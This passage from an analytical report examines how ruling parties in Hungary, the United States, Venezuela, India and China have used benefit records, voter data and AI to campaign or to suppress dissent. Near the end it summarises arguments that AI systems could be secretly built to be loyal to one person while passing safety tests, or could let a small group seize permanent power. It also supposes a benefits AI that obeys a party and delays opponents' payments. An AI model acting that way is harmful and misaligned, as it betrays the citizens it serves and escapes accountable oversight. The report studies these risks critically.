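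Much smaller effects could still have decided individual seats. TISZA won the Zala 2 constituency by fewer than 100 votes. An effect of 0.2% across the vaccine list would amount to 13,000 votes, or about 120 in each of the 106 constituencies. Using the lists could therefore have gained Fidesz a few seats in 2026, and could have mattered much more in a close election.

Comparing the votes of people who did and didn't receive the messages would not show whether the messages changed votes. Those who registered for a vaccine may have trusted the government more in the first place, and parents who got the tax letter were also eligible for the tax relief, which may itself have influenced their votes.

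### What the new government has found and changed

TISZA's two-thirds majority allows it to amend the constitution. *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), by the Polish research centre OSW, describes the government as moving quickly to dismantle the institutional foundations of Orbán's system. ODIHR's final report on the election (2026), published on 30 November, again concluded that the parties had not competed on equal terms. It recommended an explicit ban on using state resources in campaigns and a clear separation between government and party activities.

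The new government also says it has found evidence, which investigators lacked in 2022, that government data reached the party itself. In August 2026 Zoltán Tanács, a member of the new government, said there was proof that Fidesz had gained access to the personal data of people using Gondosóra, a programme that gives older people an alarm device to call for help. Népszava's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that officials had discovered a data-processing contract between Fidesz and the Government Service Centre.

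If Tanács is right, the party had a list of older people who relied on the state for help in an emergency and who might be easy to reach and frighten. But he belongs to a government that defeated Fidesz and has an interest in discrediting it. A contract alone would not show which records changed hands or whether Fidesz used them in a campaign. Investigators could look for transfer logs, copies of the data on party computers, or matching entries in the Kubatov list.

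The vaccine list passed to the new government along with the rest of the state's records. RTL's *Bíróság* (2026) reports that after the August judgment the HCLU called for the list to be destroyed. Deleting it would prevent TISZA from using it in the next election, but would not remove any copy that Fidesz might have kept.

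## The merging of federal records in the United States since 2025

American law generally restricts officials in one federal agency from looking people up in another agency's records. Since March 2025 the Trump administration has been combining records from different agencies. It has opened Social Security records to a new team of officials, linked those records to a citizenship database and demanded voter rolls from nearly every state. The government says it wants to stop fraud and find ineligible voters. Court filings describe a federal employee's agreement with a political group over voter data, but there is no public evidence that a party has used the combined records to campaign among people on benefits.

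### Why federal files were separate

In the 1960s, officials proposed a national data centre that would combine records from many agencies, probably filed by Social Security number. The public objected and the plan failed, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). In 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act to prevent anything similar.

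Under the Privacy Act, an agency generally can't pass a person's record to another agency or to outsiders without that person's consent. One exception is a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Agencies write their own lists of routine uses, but must publish them and give the public 30 days to comment. These lists can grow long, and in November 2025 the Social Security Administration (SSA) added a "Routine Use No. 49" to one of its notices. Since 1988, agencies have also needed a written agreement before matching their files by computer.

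The Privacy Act also forbids agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, for example by signing a petition. A federal version of Venezuela's Maisanta database would normally be illegal. But the rule has exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement, so officials might try to defend such a list as part of an investigation.

The Hatch Act of 1939 bars federal employees from using their position to influence an election and from campaigning at work. An official who rang pensioners from her office to ask for their votes would break it. The Act doesn't apply to the president or vice-president, and it doesn't restrict where data goes.

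Neither law clearly stops an agency from using its own mailing list to praise a government policy. No record leaves the agency, and if the message doesn't mention an election, officials can call it public information. Hungary's government used its contact lists in the same way.

### The Social Security email of July 2025

In July 2025 the Social Security Administration emailed people to praise the tax and spending law that Congress had just passed. The agency told them that most recipients would no longer pay federal income tax on their Social Security benefits, and credited President Trump. This was misleading, because the law left the tax on benefits in place. It instead added a temporary extra deduction for people aged 65 and over, which lowers the tax bill for many of them.

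The email was credit claiming through an official channel. The agency could have explained the deduction, who qualifies and when it ends, without praising anyone. But the email was not personalised in any important way, since the agency needed only a list of addresses to send it.

Nobody has measured whether the email won any votes. It went out 16 months before the next national election, so any effect had a long time to fade. The exaggeration could also have backfired when pensioners filed their tax returns. An AI system with access to their records could have told each of them how much tax they would save, which would have been more useful to them and probably better for the president. Journalists would also have found these individual messages harder to check than one email sent to everybody.

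### The order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to share more data. *Executive Order 14243* (Trump, 2025) gave the purpose as reducing duplication and helping the government detect overpayments and fraud. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), agency heads had to open their unclassified records to federal officials working on these aims and allow agencies to combine them. Agency heads also had to obtain "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money.

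State programmes matter because American states run much of the welfare system. By about July 2026, the Justice Department had sued officials in Kentucky, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Minnesota for data on people who had applied for food assistance, according to States United, a pro-democracy group. Of all the records in these disputes, the food assistance data is the most like the Indian beneficiary databases, because it shows who has asked the government for help.

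A later president could revoke the order. *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025, would make the order permanent law. The House sent the bill to a committee.

Much of the early access went to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created in January 2025 to modernise federal technology and cut costs. *DOGE Data Protection* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that Congress and the public had no assurance that several agencies had protected the systems and data DOGE could reach. Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reports that four agencies gave incomplete information and two didn't engage with the audit at all. One of the two was the Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays benefits to former soldiers and runs their hospitals. Because the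 department didn't engage, the lack of evidence that anyone misused its files is not very reassuring.

DOGE's temporary organisation closed on 4 July 2026, but the GAO notes that its staff in the agencies may carry on working.

### The "Voter Data Agreement"

The SSA was not one of the six agencies in that audit, but more is known about what DOGE did there because unions sued. On 20 March 2025 a federal judge temporarily restricted DOGE's access to personal data. The Supreme Court let the access continue that June, according to *Trump administration admits to mishandling private Social Security data*, a statement by AFSCME, one of the unions.

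In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected several statements it had made to the judge in *AFSCME v. SSA*. Swift (2026) forwarded the correction to the appeals court on the unions' behalf. According to the government's account, a political advocacy group contacted two members of the SSA's DOGE team in March 2025 and asked them to analyse voter rolls it had acquired. The group said it wanted to find evidence of fraud and overturn election results in certain states. One of them signed a "Voter Data Agreement" as an SSA employee and sent it to the group on 24 March. The agency had not approved the agreement and didn't learn of it until November.

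Emails suggest that the group may have wanted the team to match its voter rolls with Social Security data. The SSA said it had seen no evidence that the group received any of that data, but it made two Hatch Act referrals to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates alleged violations of the act.

This is the best-documented link between federal benefit files and a political group, and its purpose was to challenge election results. The group could have used Social Security data to look for voters who had died or appeared not to be citizens. The government's account includes nothing about contacting pensioners or using AI.

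The SSA also can't fully account for the data that left its systems. Between 7 and 17 March 2025, team members shared data through an unapproved server run by an outside company, Cloudflare. The agency doesn't know exactly what they shared or whether it is still there. On 3 March, a team member had also emailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security, copying in a senior DOGE adviser and a DOGE-affiliated employee at another department. The SSA believes the file contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but it hasn't been able to open it. Because the agency can't trace all of its data, it can't prove that no political party has a copy. This is a more serious problem than the emailed file itself, since a thousand names would be of little use in a national campaign.

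In July 2026 two Democratic senators, Sheldon Whitehouse and Ron Wyden, were still demanding answers from the SSA's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, about DOGE's moves at the SSA. Bracken (2026), in *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’*, reports that they were dissatisfied with his earlier answers.

### Linking Social Security to citizenship checks

The Department of Homeland Security runs a system called SAVE, which agencies have long used to check whether immigrants qualify for benefits. Until May 2025, users could look up only one person at a time and usually needed that person's immigration number. SAVE therefore held little about citizens born in the United States.

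On 25 March 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to help states check the citizenship of voters. Two months later the department launched a new version of SAVE that searches Social Security records, covers citizens by birth and accepts long lists of people. An election official uploads a spreadsheet with names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. The system sends it to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether each person matches a record, whether they have died and what citizenship the record shows.

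The citizenship data is often out of date. Immigrants who become citizens don't have to tell the SSA until they request a new card or claim a benefit, so someone who got a Social Security number before becoming a citizen may still be listed as a non-citizen. Homeland Security staff knew of this weakness and wrote in internal documents in 2025 that the new system was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. Some states have since cancelled the voter registrations of citizens whom SAVE wrongly identified as non-citizens.

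In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the expanded system. She found that it violated the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers and the Privacy Act's rules on disclosure and public notice. On 25 September the Supreme Court suspended her order while the government appeals, with three justices dissenting (*Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). States can therefore keep using SAVE for now.

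The majority reasoned that the federal government must answer states that ask about a voter's citizenship, and that the order kept it from using the program it thought best for answering them. Lotz (2026), in *Trump administration can use revamped voter screening tool for now, SCOTUS rules*, also quotes the department's top lawyer, who said the government only wanted to "help states stop noncitizens from illegally voting". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied in her dissent that most states can't remove voters systematically in the 90 days before a federal election, so the government would lose little by waiting.

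SAVE would be a poor tool for persuasion. Its results include no phone number, benefit amount or record of late payments that a campaign could use to tailor a message to a pensioner, though they can be used to remove her from the voter roll.

Suppose a state has 5 million registered voters and SAVE wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 5,000 citizens. If half don't prove their citizenship in time, 2,500 lose their registration. If all 2,500 would have voted, 60% for the opposition and the rest for the ruling party, the ruling party would gain a net 500 votes. In this made-up example, five people would lose their vote for every net vote the party gained. Such errors could decide only a very close election, but they are serious for the people who can't vote, whatever the result.

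### The demand for state voter rolls

The federal government has no national voter roll, because states register voters. The Justice Department demanded complete rolls from 49 states and Washington, D.C., including voters' addresses, birth dates, driver's licence numbers and Social Security numbers. *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ’s nationwide voter roll crusade* (Rivas, 2026) reports that at least 18 states complied. It was published by Democracy Docket, a news site whose founder represents Democratic campaigns. The department passed rolls to Homeland Security, which ran them through SAVE. States in the programme agreed to remove within 45 days any voters the Justice Department found ineligible.

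The department sued the states that refused. By about July 2026, judges had decided 11 of its 31 lawsuits and rejected its demands every time, according to States United. CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information* describes the first appeals court ruling, which also went against the department.

On 9 October 2026 Sooknanan struck down the whole policy, including the department's use of rolls that states had handed over willingly. She found that none of the laws the department relied on authorised the programme. The department had also argued that it could keep the rolls in an existing set of investigation files because everyone on a voter roll could count as a "subject" of a fraud investigation. Sooknanan called this "nonsensical".

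The department appealed and asked the judge to suspend the ruling during the appeal. It now described its letters to the states as polite requests, although they had used the word "demanding". The judge refused to suspend the ruling on 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026). States may still check their own rolls with SAVE.

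Two further developments suggest the government intends to go beyond checking names for states. In September 2026 the Justice Department told a court that Homeland Security agents had used Social Security data in a broad search for voting fraud. Knutson (2026), in *DOJ partially confirms DHS whistleblower allegations in new notice to federal court*, writes that this partly confirmed a whistleblower's report. The whistleblower also alleged that officers had used personal data to illegally access voter registration files.

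In March 2026 Trump also ordered Homeland Security to compile a list of citizens for each state. In August the Supreme Court let the order go ahead, treating it as an internal instruction from the president to a subordinate. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges*, notes that the justices did not promise to uphold whatever the government did under the order. In September the Court struck down a Postal Service rule on mail-in voting.

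### What the merged files could offer a campaign

The Social Security numbers would be the most useful part of the voter rolls for a party that wanted to contact people on benefits, because a computer could use them to match the rolls with benefit files, much as Aadhaar numbers allow in India. The combined record would show what benefits someone receives, where she lives and, in many states, her party and how often she votes.

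With both files, a party could list pensioners who vote regularly, belong to neither main party and are waiting for a late payment. No court filing or audit described here shows that anyone has made such a list. To make one, someone would have to take payment records from the SSA, match them to the rolls and give the results to a campaign. Each transfer would probably break the Privacy Act, and the officials could also face Hatch Act complaints.

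An agency that contacted people itself could avoid some of these risks. For example, the SSA could build a chatbot that answers questions about late payments and mentions the president's tax law. The agency would not have to give the party any data or know how anyone votes. Many recipients would already support the president and many others never would, but as the July 2025 email showed, an agency can message everyone on its list at very little cost.

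### What challengers can already get

American campaigns can learn a good deal about voters without federal files. In *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), the political scientist Eitan Hersh found that they rely mainly on public records, above all the voter files that states release, so what they know depends on state law. Where a state registers voters by party, campaigns can tell likely supporters from opponents fairly well. Elsewhere they have to guess, and commercial data such as shopping habits helps less than people tend to assume. Hersh also noted that the politicians who decide which records are public use those records in their own campaigns.

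In 2026, David Kloiber, who was behind in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Kentucky, used AI to turn such data into personalised letters to tens of thousands of voters. Government Technology's *Congressional Candidate Uses AI to Write to Thousands* describes how he and a friend built the system with free software. They took voter files, searched the web for details such as people's jobs, and replaced each name with a number before giving the data to the AI. The AI then wrote each letter in Kloiber's style, mentioning the person's work, neighbourhood or voting history and linking it to a bill he planned to introduce. Another program put the names back in.

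Generating the letters used about $500 of energy, and the whole mailing cost a little under $50,000. If there were 30,000 letters, each cost less than 2 cents to write and about $1.65 in total. AI has made the writing almost free, but a challenger still has to pay for delivery, whereas a government with up-to-date email addresses pays very little.

The letters got mixed reactions. Diane Arnson Svarlien, who translates the Greek playwright Euripides, got one that praised her translations and the free books she gives to families. She recognised it as AI writing and was amused, but was still choosing between two of Kloiber's rivals. Mike McKinley's letter thanked him for coaching football and his wife for her work as a nurse, but she had never been a nurse. McKinley, who works in public schools, said he would vote for another candidate. Kloiber and his friend didn't check every letter, so nobody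 knows how many contained such mistakes.

Accurate letters could also annoy people. When Kloiber looked up those who had complained that he knew too much, he found that most had received letters mentioning only their street and that they had voted in the last two primaries. Campaigns routinely buy files that contain both facts. A letter that quoted someone's disability payment would probably upset them more, so an incumbent might have to hide some of what it knew.

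Open data therefore considerably narrows the incumbent's lead in choosing whom to contact and what to write. It may even put a challenger ahead, since a public voter file can show a person's party and turnout, which a Social Security file does not. But rivals still have to use what is available, and strategists told Javaid that Republicans, the party in power in 2026, have taken up AI faster than Democrats, some of whom worry about its effects on jobs and the environment.

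A challenger can't buy the date of a pensioner's last payment or the reason her claim is late, and can't write to her as the Social Security Administration. An opposition member of Congress can get some of this information, because the agency will discuss a claim with the member's office if the constituent consents in writing. But the pensioner has to ask for help first, and a candidate who doesn't yet hold office can't offer it in the same way.

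## Whether a campaign advantage becomes lasting power

A ruling party that wins re-election keeps control of the government's beneficiary records for another term. It can add data from new programmes, new contact details and anything people tell its chatbots. It also appoints some of the judges and regulators who decide whether it may use those records in a campaign. If each victory makes the next one easier, a small advantage could grow until voters can hardly vote the party out.

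Hungary went through much of this sequence, yet Fidesz lost heavily in 2026 after years of falling living standards, so an entrenched party can still lose power if it performs poorly.

A ruling party can also split, and benefit records do not protect it from its own generals. In April 2002 senior Venezuelan officers removed President Hugo Chávez from office, and his supporters in the army reinstated him two days later. Voters may turn against a party if they discover that it has used their records, and rivals can buy AI systems too. If the ruling party loses power, the loop begins to favour the winner, who takes over the records and the power of appointment.

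### How many elections a lead would win

Suppose the incumbent's margin over its main rival varies between elections around an average lead of L percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the margins follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance of winning any one election is

w = Φ(L/5),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its average. The chance of winning exactly k elections and then losing is wᵏ(1 − w). Averaging over all values of k gives w/(1 − w) expected wins before the first defeat.

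| Average lead (points) | Chance of winning each election | Expected consecutive wins | Chance of winning five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 1.1 | 4% |
| 1 | 58% | 1.4 | 7% |
| 3.6 | 76% | 3.2 | 26% |
| 5 | 84% | 5.3 | 42% |
| 10 | 98% | 43 | 89% |

The leads of 0.4 and 3.6 points come from the earlier hypothetical cases, in which AI conversations won the party 0.2 or 1.8 votes for every hundred people on its list. Both leads assume that the list covers every voter and that each vote is taken from the main rival, which doubles its effect on the lead. The party would hardly notice the smaller lead, but with the larger one it would win about three elections in a row instead of one. The larger lead requires accurate phone numbers, a 20% conversation rate and no response from the rival.

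The calculation also assumes that each election result is independent of the last, but governments stay popular or unpopular for years. If half of all ruling parties have a steady lead of 5 points and the other half steadily trail by 5, the average lead is zero, but the average run is 2.7 wins instead of 1 because the popular parties keep winning. A long run of victories is therefore weak evidence that a party has an unfair advantage.

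If a ruling party captures the regulators, its lead then depends on its earlier wins. Suppose a party starts with a lead of 1 point and gains another point with each victory, up to a maximum of 5. On average it would win 2.6 elections in a row, about twice as many as with a constant lead of 1 point but only half as many as with a constant lead of 5. It has a 42% chance of losing the first election, before its lead has grown, and only a 22% chance of winning the four elections it needs to reach the full lead. If the lead could grow without limit, about one such party in eight would never lose. If voters grew tired of the government and its lead shrank by a point each term as a result, the lead would never grow.

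Regulators could also change the vote margin the ruling party needs to stay in power. If they draw constituencies so that the party keeps power even when it trails by 4 points, an average lead of 1 point makes it as secure as an average lead of 5 points would under boundaries that favour neither side.

Fidesz lost the 2026 election by 14.6 points. If its average lead had still been 5 points, the chance of a result that bad would have been about one in 20,000, so its average lead had much more likely fallen sharply. An advantage of a few points helps a party survive ordinary bad luck, but not the loss of a large part of its support.

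### Venezuela's list of petition signers

Chávez won the presidency in December 1998, and his movement held it for about 27 years, until the United States removed his successor, Nicolás Maduro. The best evidence on how the government used personal data against its opponents comes from the petitions that led to the 2004 referendum on removing Chávez. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) measured what happened to the people who signed them.

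More than 4.7 million Venezuelans signed at least one of three petitions for a referendum on the president. The electoral council accepted the first, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision and appointed a new council with a pro-government majority. The new council rejected the second petition and supervised the signing of the third, at 2,700 official stations over four days in late 2003. Opponents could therefore seek a referendum only by giving a verified list of their names to a body loyal to the president. A billboard in Caracas carried the warning "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not," and a pro-government legislator, Luis Tascón, published the names of those who had signed any of the three petitions on his website.

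The third list went into Maisanta, the searchable database that also showed who took part in certain social programmes. After Chávez won the referendum in August 2004, copies spread through the public sector. Hsieh and colleagues compared signers with other people in national household surveys from 1997 to 2006. The surveys contained no names, so the researchers matched people by sex, date of birth and small district, which was usually enough to tell whether someone had signed.

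The pay gap between the two groups was stable until 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5% relative to everyone else's. Their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points according to this working paper, or 1.3 according to the published version, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011). Signers became less likely to have a public-sector job and more likely to work informally, which usually meant lower pay and less security.

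Hsieh and colleagues tested whether government policy had hurt the kinds of people who tended to sign, such as the better educated, without anyone consulting a list. They looked at people who had not signed but had similar schooling or worked in the same sectors and occupations, and found no clear fall in their pay. The losses were also concentrated among people who had signed the third petition, whose pay fell by about 9%. Those who had signed only the first or second had no measurable loss, although their names had been online too. This suggests that officials used Maisanta, which listed only signers of the third petition. Use of the list may not explain the whole loss, since the pay of third-petition signers had already fallen by about 3% in 2003 and 2004.

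This is good evidence of punishment, but it doesn't show that the punishment won votes, because the referendum was already over. Even before the referendum, threats had failed to deter many people. When the council questioned 1.2 million signatures on the third petition, more than half of those signers came back in May 2004 to confirm them. Some may have reasoned that the government already had their names, so confirming would add little risk.

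The list also did not stop the opposition from winning the legislative election of December 2015 by a landslide. Penfold (2018) reports in *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* that the government responded by jailing opposition leaders, banning parties and stripping the new legislature of its powers. The government was entrenched by the definition used here, because it stayed in power after losing most voters' support. It did so through measures that made an election result meaningless, which a database cannot do.

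### The Fatherland Card

Maduro launched the Carnet de la Patria, or "Fatherland Card", at the end of 2016. Axios' *Votes for butter* (2018) says the card records its holder's economic status, benefits and participation in elections, and that about half of Venezuela's 30 million people carried one by March 2018. The Chinese company ZTE built the card's database and a payment system. According to the Taipei Times (2018), this work was part of a $70 million "national security" effort, and ZTE staff worked inside the state telecoms company that managed the data.

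The government first used the card on a large scale at the regional elections of October 2017. People could renew the card, which they needed for subsidised food, at "Red Points" that the government set up next to polling stations. Some voters said they had to leave their card there while they voted and collect it afterwards. By late afternoon, staff could see who had not renewed and contact them. Penfold notes that nobody could confirm how widespread the stricter practices were.

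Staff at a Red Point could check whether someone had come to vote, but not whom they had chosen. The Organization of American States' *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region* cites numerous testimonies that officials used the card to check how people voted, but the method it describes would reveal only turnout. In April 2018, Maduro said he intended to reward those who registered at a Red Point after voting in the presidential election that May. This matches Nichter's description of turnout buying almost exactly. The card could still have affected people's choices, because someone who is hungry and hands over a food card on the way to vote may not trust the ballot to be secret.

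The government won 18 of the 23 governorships in 2017 with 54% of the vote, during hyperinflation and severe food shortages. Penfold thinks it highly likely that the food programme and the card swayed the urban vote, but his survey figures support this only weakly. Among people registered for the food programme, 63% voted, compared with official turnout of 61%. Of those registered people who voted, 60% chose the government, 6 points more than nationally, but poor people were already more likely to support it. The comparison could also hide a real effect if many registered people would otherwise have stayed at home.

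Penfold also argues that 656,000 of the government's votes could only have come from former opposition voters. As with De La O's precinct totals in Mexico, this doesn't follow, because new voters could have backed the government while opposition voters stayed at home. Penfold doesn't rule out ballot stuffing either, which could have added votes without anyone being persuaded or threatened.

In 2022 the state of Barinas unexpectedly had to repeat its election for governor, which allowed a better comparison. In *How Clientelism Works*, Rodríguez (2024) compared voters there with voters in the state of Apure and found that the extra election made people in Barinas more likely to receive food packages. The increase was larger for moderate opposition and third-party voters, which Rodríguez points out fits Stokes's prediction that parties will give benefits to mild opponents. The 2004 database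 showed the reverse, with reliable supporters more likely to be in the cash programmes. The Barinas comparison does not show whether the food changed anyone's vote.

A foreign power removed Maduro, so we can't tell from his fall whether Venezuelans could have voted him out. La República's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026) describes growing pressure for a vote almost 11 months after his removal. *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date* (Martinez, 2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 the acting president promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but gave no date.

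### Facial recognition and protest in China

AI played no documented part in the Venezuelan cases. The best evidence that AI can help a government stay in control comes from China, where the Communist Party doesn't face competitive national elections and worries more about protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. They identified which contracts police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

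When unrest in a Chinese prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation, local agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. An economic boom might have caused both the unrest and the spending, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to test this. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city protest too, but it gives the police there no separate reason to buy software. Purchases also rose after unrest that the weather had helped to cause, and by more than in the first estimate.

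To find out whether the software worked, they compared how much the same kind of weather increased unrest in places with more and less AI. Where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, favourable weather increased unrest by about a quarter less, so weather that would otherwise bring eight extra incidents would bring about six. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone made no difference.

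Local governments didn't buy AI at random, so places with more of it might have been better run or more repressive in other ways. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no similar effect, which makes good government a less likely explanation. The estimate of a quarter has a wide margin of error. It just misses the usual standard of statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis, but meets it once Beraja and colleagues control for population.

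Beraja and colleagues also found that companies that won a security contract after local unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including commercial products, and became more likely to export. Unrest thus led to purchases, which helped suppress later unrest and paid for better software. The researchers caution that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI.

Other governments can buy the same technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. Institutions in the importing countries tended to deteriorate at the same time, but the imports may not have caused the decline, because a government that is already dismantling its courts may also want surveillance technology.

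### Why threats may outlast persuasion

The evidence from Venezuela and China concerns coercion. Venezuelan officials could take away a job or a food parcel, and Chinese police could identify a face in a crowd. Someone who stays away from a protest because of the cameras may be as angry as before. Her silence depends on the police being able to watch her, but it doesn't fade after a few months as the opinion changes in the AI experiments did.

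Threats also become more effective as a ruling party becomes safer. In the earlier example, a patient voter with a benefit of 100 would make a sacrifice of up to 14 to comply if the incumbent had an even chance of winning each election. That limit rises to 18 if the incumbent has a one-point lead, which gives it a 58% chance, and to 38 if it has a five-point lead, which gives it an 84% chance. Her compliance then makes the party safer still. There is no obvious reason why an argument for a housing grant should also become more convincing as the party becomes safer.

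The process can reverse just as quickly. Once people expect the party to lose, the threat weakens, more of them defect, and defeat becomes more likely. This resembles Phillips's account of Brazilian patrons who had begun to look beatable. A party that relies on fear may therefore look secure until shortly before it falls.

### The cases compared

The table compares these cases with those from India, Hungary and the United States. Several of the entries on records rest on allegations.

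| Case | Records | Role of AI | Courts, regulators and media | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2024 | Benefit databases and a list of phone subscribers | Automated calls and chatbots, with no sign of generative AI | Election Commission ordered the messages to stop | BJP stayed in office but lost its majority |
| Andhra Pradesh, 2019 | Aadhaar records held by the TDP's app company | None documented | Police under a rival state government investigated | TDP lost |
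| Andhra Pradesh, 2019–2024 | Volunteers' household surveys and payment records | None documented | High court restored some benefits; Election Commission barred the volunteers | YSRCP lost |
| Chhattisgarh, 2018 | List of people given free phones (alleged) | None; human callers | State electoral officer told the agency not to share the list | BJP lost |
| Puducherry, 2021 | Phone numbers linked to Aadhaar (alleged) | None documented | High court ordered an investigation | BJP's alliance won |
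| Karnataka, 2024 | State benefit lists (alleged) | None; human callers | No known ruling | Congress candidate lost |
| Kerala, 2026 | State payroll data | None documented | High court stopped the messages, then dismissed the case | Left government lost |
| Hungary, 2022 | Vaccine registrations and family tax records | None documented in government messages | Ruling party's appointees dominated several bodies | Fidesz won easily |
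| Hungary, 2026 | Vaccine registrations and other public-service data | Videos for a general audience | Much the same as in 2022 | Fidesz lost heavily |
| United States, since 2025 | Social Security data linked to citizenship checks | None documented in campaigning with the data | Courts blocked some programmes; the Supreme Court let others continue | No presidential election yet |
| Venezuela, 2003–2006 | Petition signers, voter roll and social programmes | None documented | Electoral council had a pro-government majority | Chávez survived the referendum; signers lost pay and jobs |
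| Venezuela, 2017–2018 | Benefits card with a record of voting | None documented | Government jailed opponents and banned parties | Government won the 2017 regional elections |
| China, 2013–2020 | Police and camera data | Facial recognition | One party controls the state | Less unrest where police had more AI |

Detailed records did not guarantee long rule. The YSRCP had perhaps the most personal data of any party in the table, and it lost after one term. Fidesz, which had friendly regulators as well as data, won four elections in a row and then lost the fifth. Only Venezuela's government kept power after a landslide defeat in a national election.

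None of these governments is known to have combined control of the courts, benefit records and an AI system that holds real conversations, so the table can't show what that combination would achieve. It can't separate the effect of the records from the effect of controlling the courts either, because governments that capture courts also gain easier access to data.

### Why the known cases may mislead

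Many of the ruling parties in the table lost, but this doesn't show that using records is useless or harmful, because misuse is easier to discover after a defeat. A party that stays in power keeps control of the evidence, while a new government can open its predecessor's files, as Hungary's did when it announced the data contract between Fidesz and a government agency. After a defeat, witnesses also have less to fear, and courts may become bolder.

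Suppose 100 ruling parties misuse benefit records, and 60 of them win the next election. If investigators uncover the misuse in half of the 40 parties that lost but in only a tenth of those that won, they will know of 20 losers and 6 winners. Defeats would then make up 77% of the known cases, although only 40% of the parties lost.

Two other kinds of selection can bias the evidence. Parties that expect to lose have more reason to take risks with data, which would make misuse look less effective than it is. Researchers also study Venezuela and China partly because their rulers lasted so long, and a short-lived government that tried the same methods and failed would attract less attention. That would make the methods look more effective than they are.

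Researchers could avoid much of this bias by choosing cases before they know the results. They might start with the 62 countries that had social registries by 2024, record which ruling parties could access the data, and follow all of them through several elections. They would still miss secret misuse, but they wouldn't need to detect it to compare parties that gained access to linked records with parties that did not.

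### The case for long-run concern

History may be a poor guide if AI ends rulers' dependence on other people, which has always limited their power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these groups can refuse. If AI systems and robots could do all this work, a leader could make them loyal to himself alone. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force, and he could eventually replace even his closest allies.

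Davidson and colleagues describe two further dangers. Someone could secretly build loyalty to one person into AI systems that pass every safety test and are later used by an army. A few officials or company executives could also gain sole access to AI that plans, persuades and hacks better than any human. They argue that people who seized power in these ways could keep it indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals.

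The argument applies to benefit offices as well as armies. A former volunteer later told a journalist that local leaders in Garapadu needed volunteers to remove opponents from the benefit lists. An AI system that processed every claim and obeyed the ruling party could delay the same payments without involving anyone who might object or talk. For example, it could notify a pensioner waiting for her housing grant that a form was missing.

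A ruler with such systems wouldn't need to persuade voters, so a campaign advantage would matter mainly because it could decide who governs when the systems arrive. The tenure calculation gives every term equal weight. But if one government could make itself irremovable, even a one-point lead would matter a great deal, because it would raise the incumbent's chance of winning the decisive election from 50% to 58%.

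A ruling party that uses a chatbot to persuade pensioners is still many steps from permanent rule. Davidson and colleagues wrote about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and said it was far more advanced than the systems of April 2025. AI has improved quickly since then, but for permanent rule a government would also have to hand over most of its army and civil service to AI. None of the cases above comes close to that. AI officials could even make abuse harder if they refused unlawful orders and recorded who gave them.

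Davidson and colleagues would accept much of this. They believe that countermeasures, such as rules that AI systems must follow the law and that government AI must not serve partisan interests, could reduce the risk to very low levels. They favour acting early because a leader who already controls the systems could remove many of the safeguards. This is a good reason for caution even if the danger is unlikely, but it isn't evidence of how likely the danger is.

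### The sceptical case

Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, summarises an argument he made with Sacha Altay that AI will have only a limited effect on elections in the near future. They argue this because people rarely change deeply held political views and tend to distrust political messages, and because campaigns must compete with many others for people's attention. Simon adds that participants in the main experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot, and that personalisation contributed little to its success in persuading them.

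Evidence from real campaigns supports him on attention. Fewer than one in a hundred Wisconsin voters answered the AI texts sent to them in 2026. His argument about persuasion itself is weaker. In the contests between AI and human experts, none of Hackenburg and colleagues' 318 estimates of individual people's persuasiveness was higher than the AI's average. The AI's lead was also larger among people who were initially more opposed to the proposal (8.7 points) than among those who were more favourable (3.7 points), though the latter had less room to move. However, the contests measured views on policies, and party loyalty is probably harder to shift.

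A government can also get round part of the attention problem through its helplines, though nobody has tested whether such calls would change votes.

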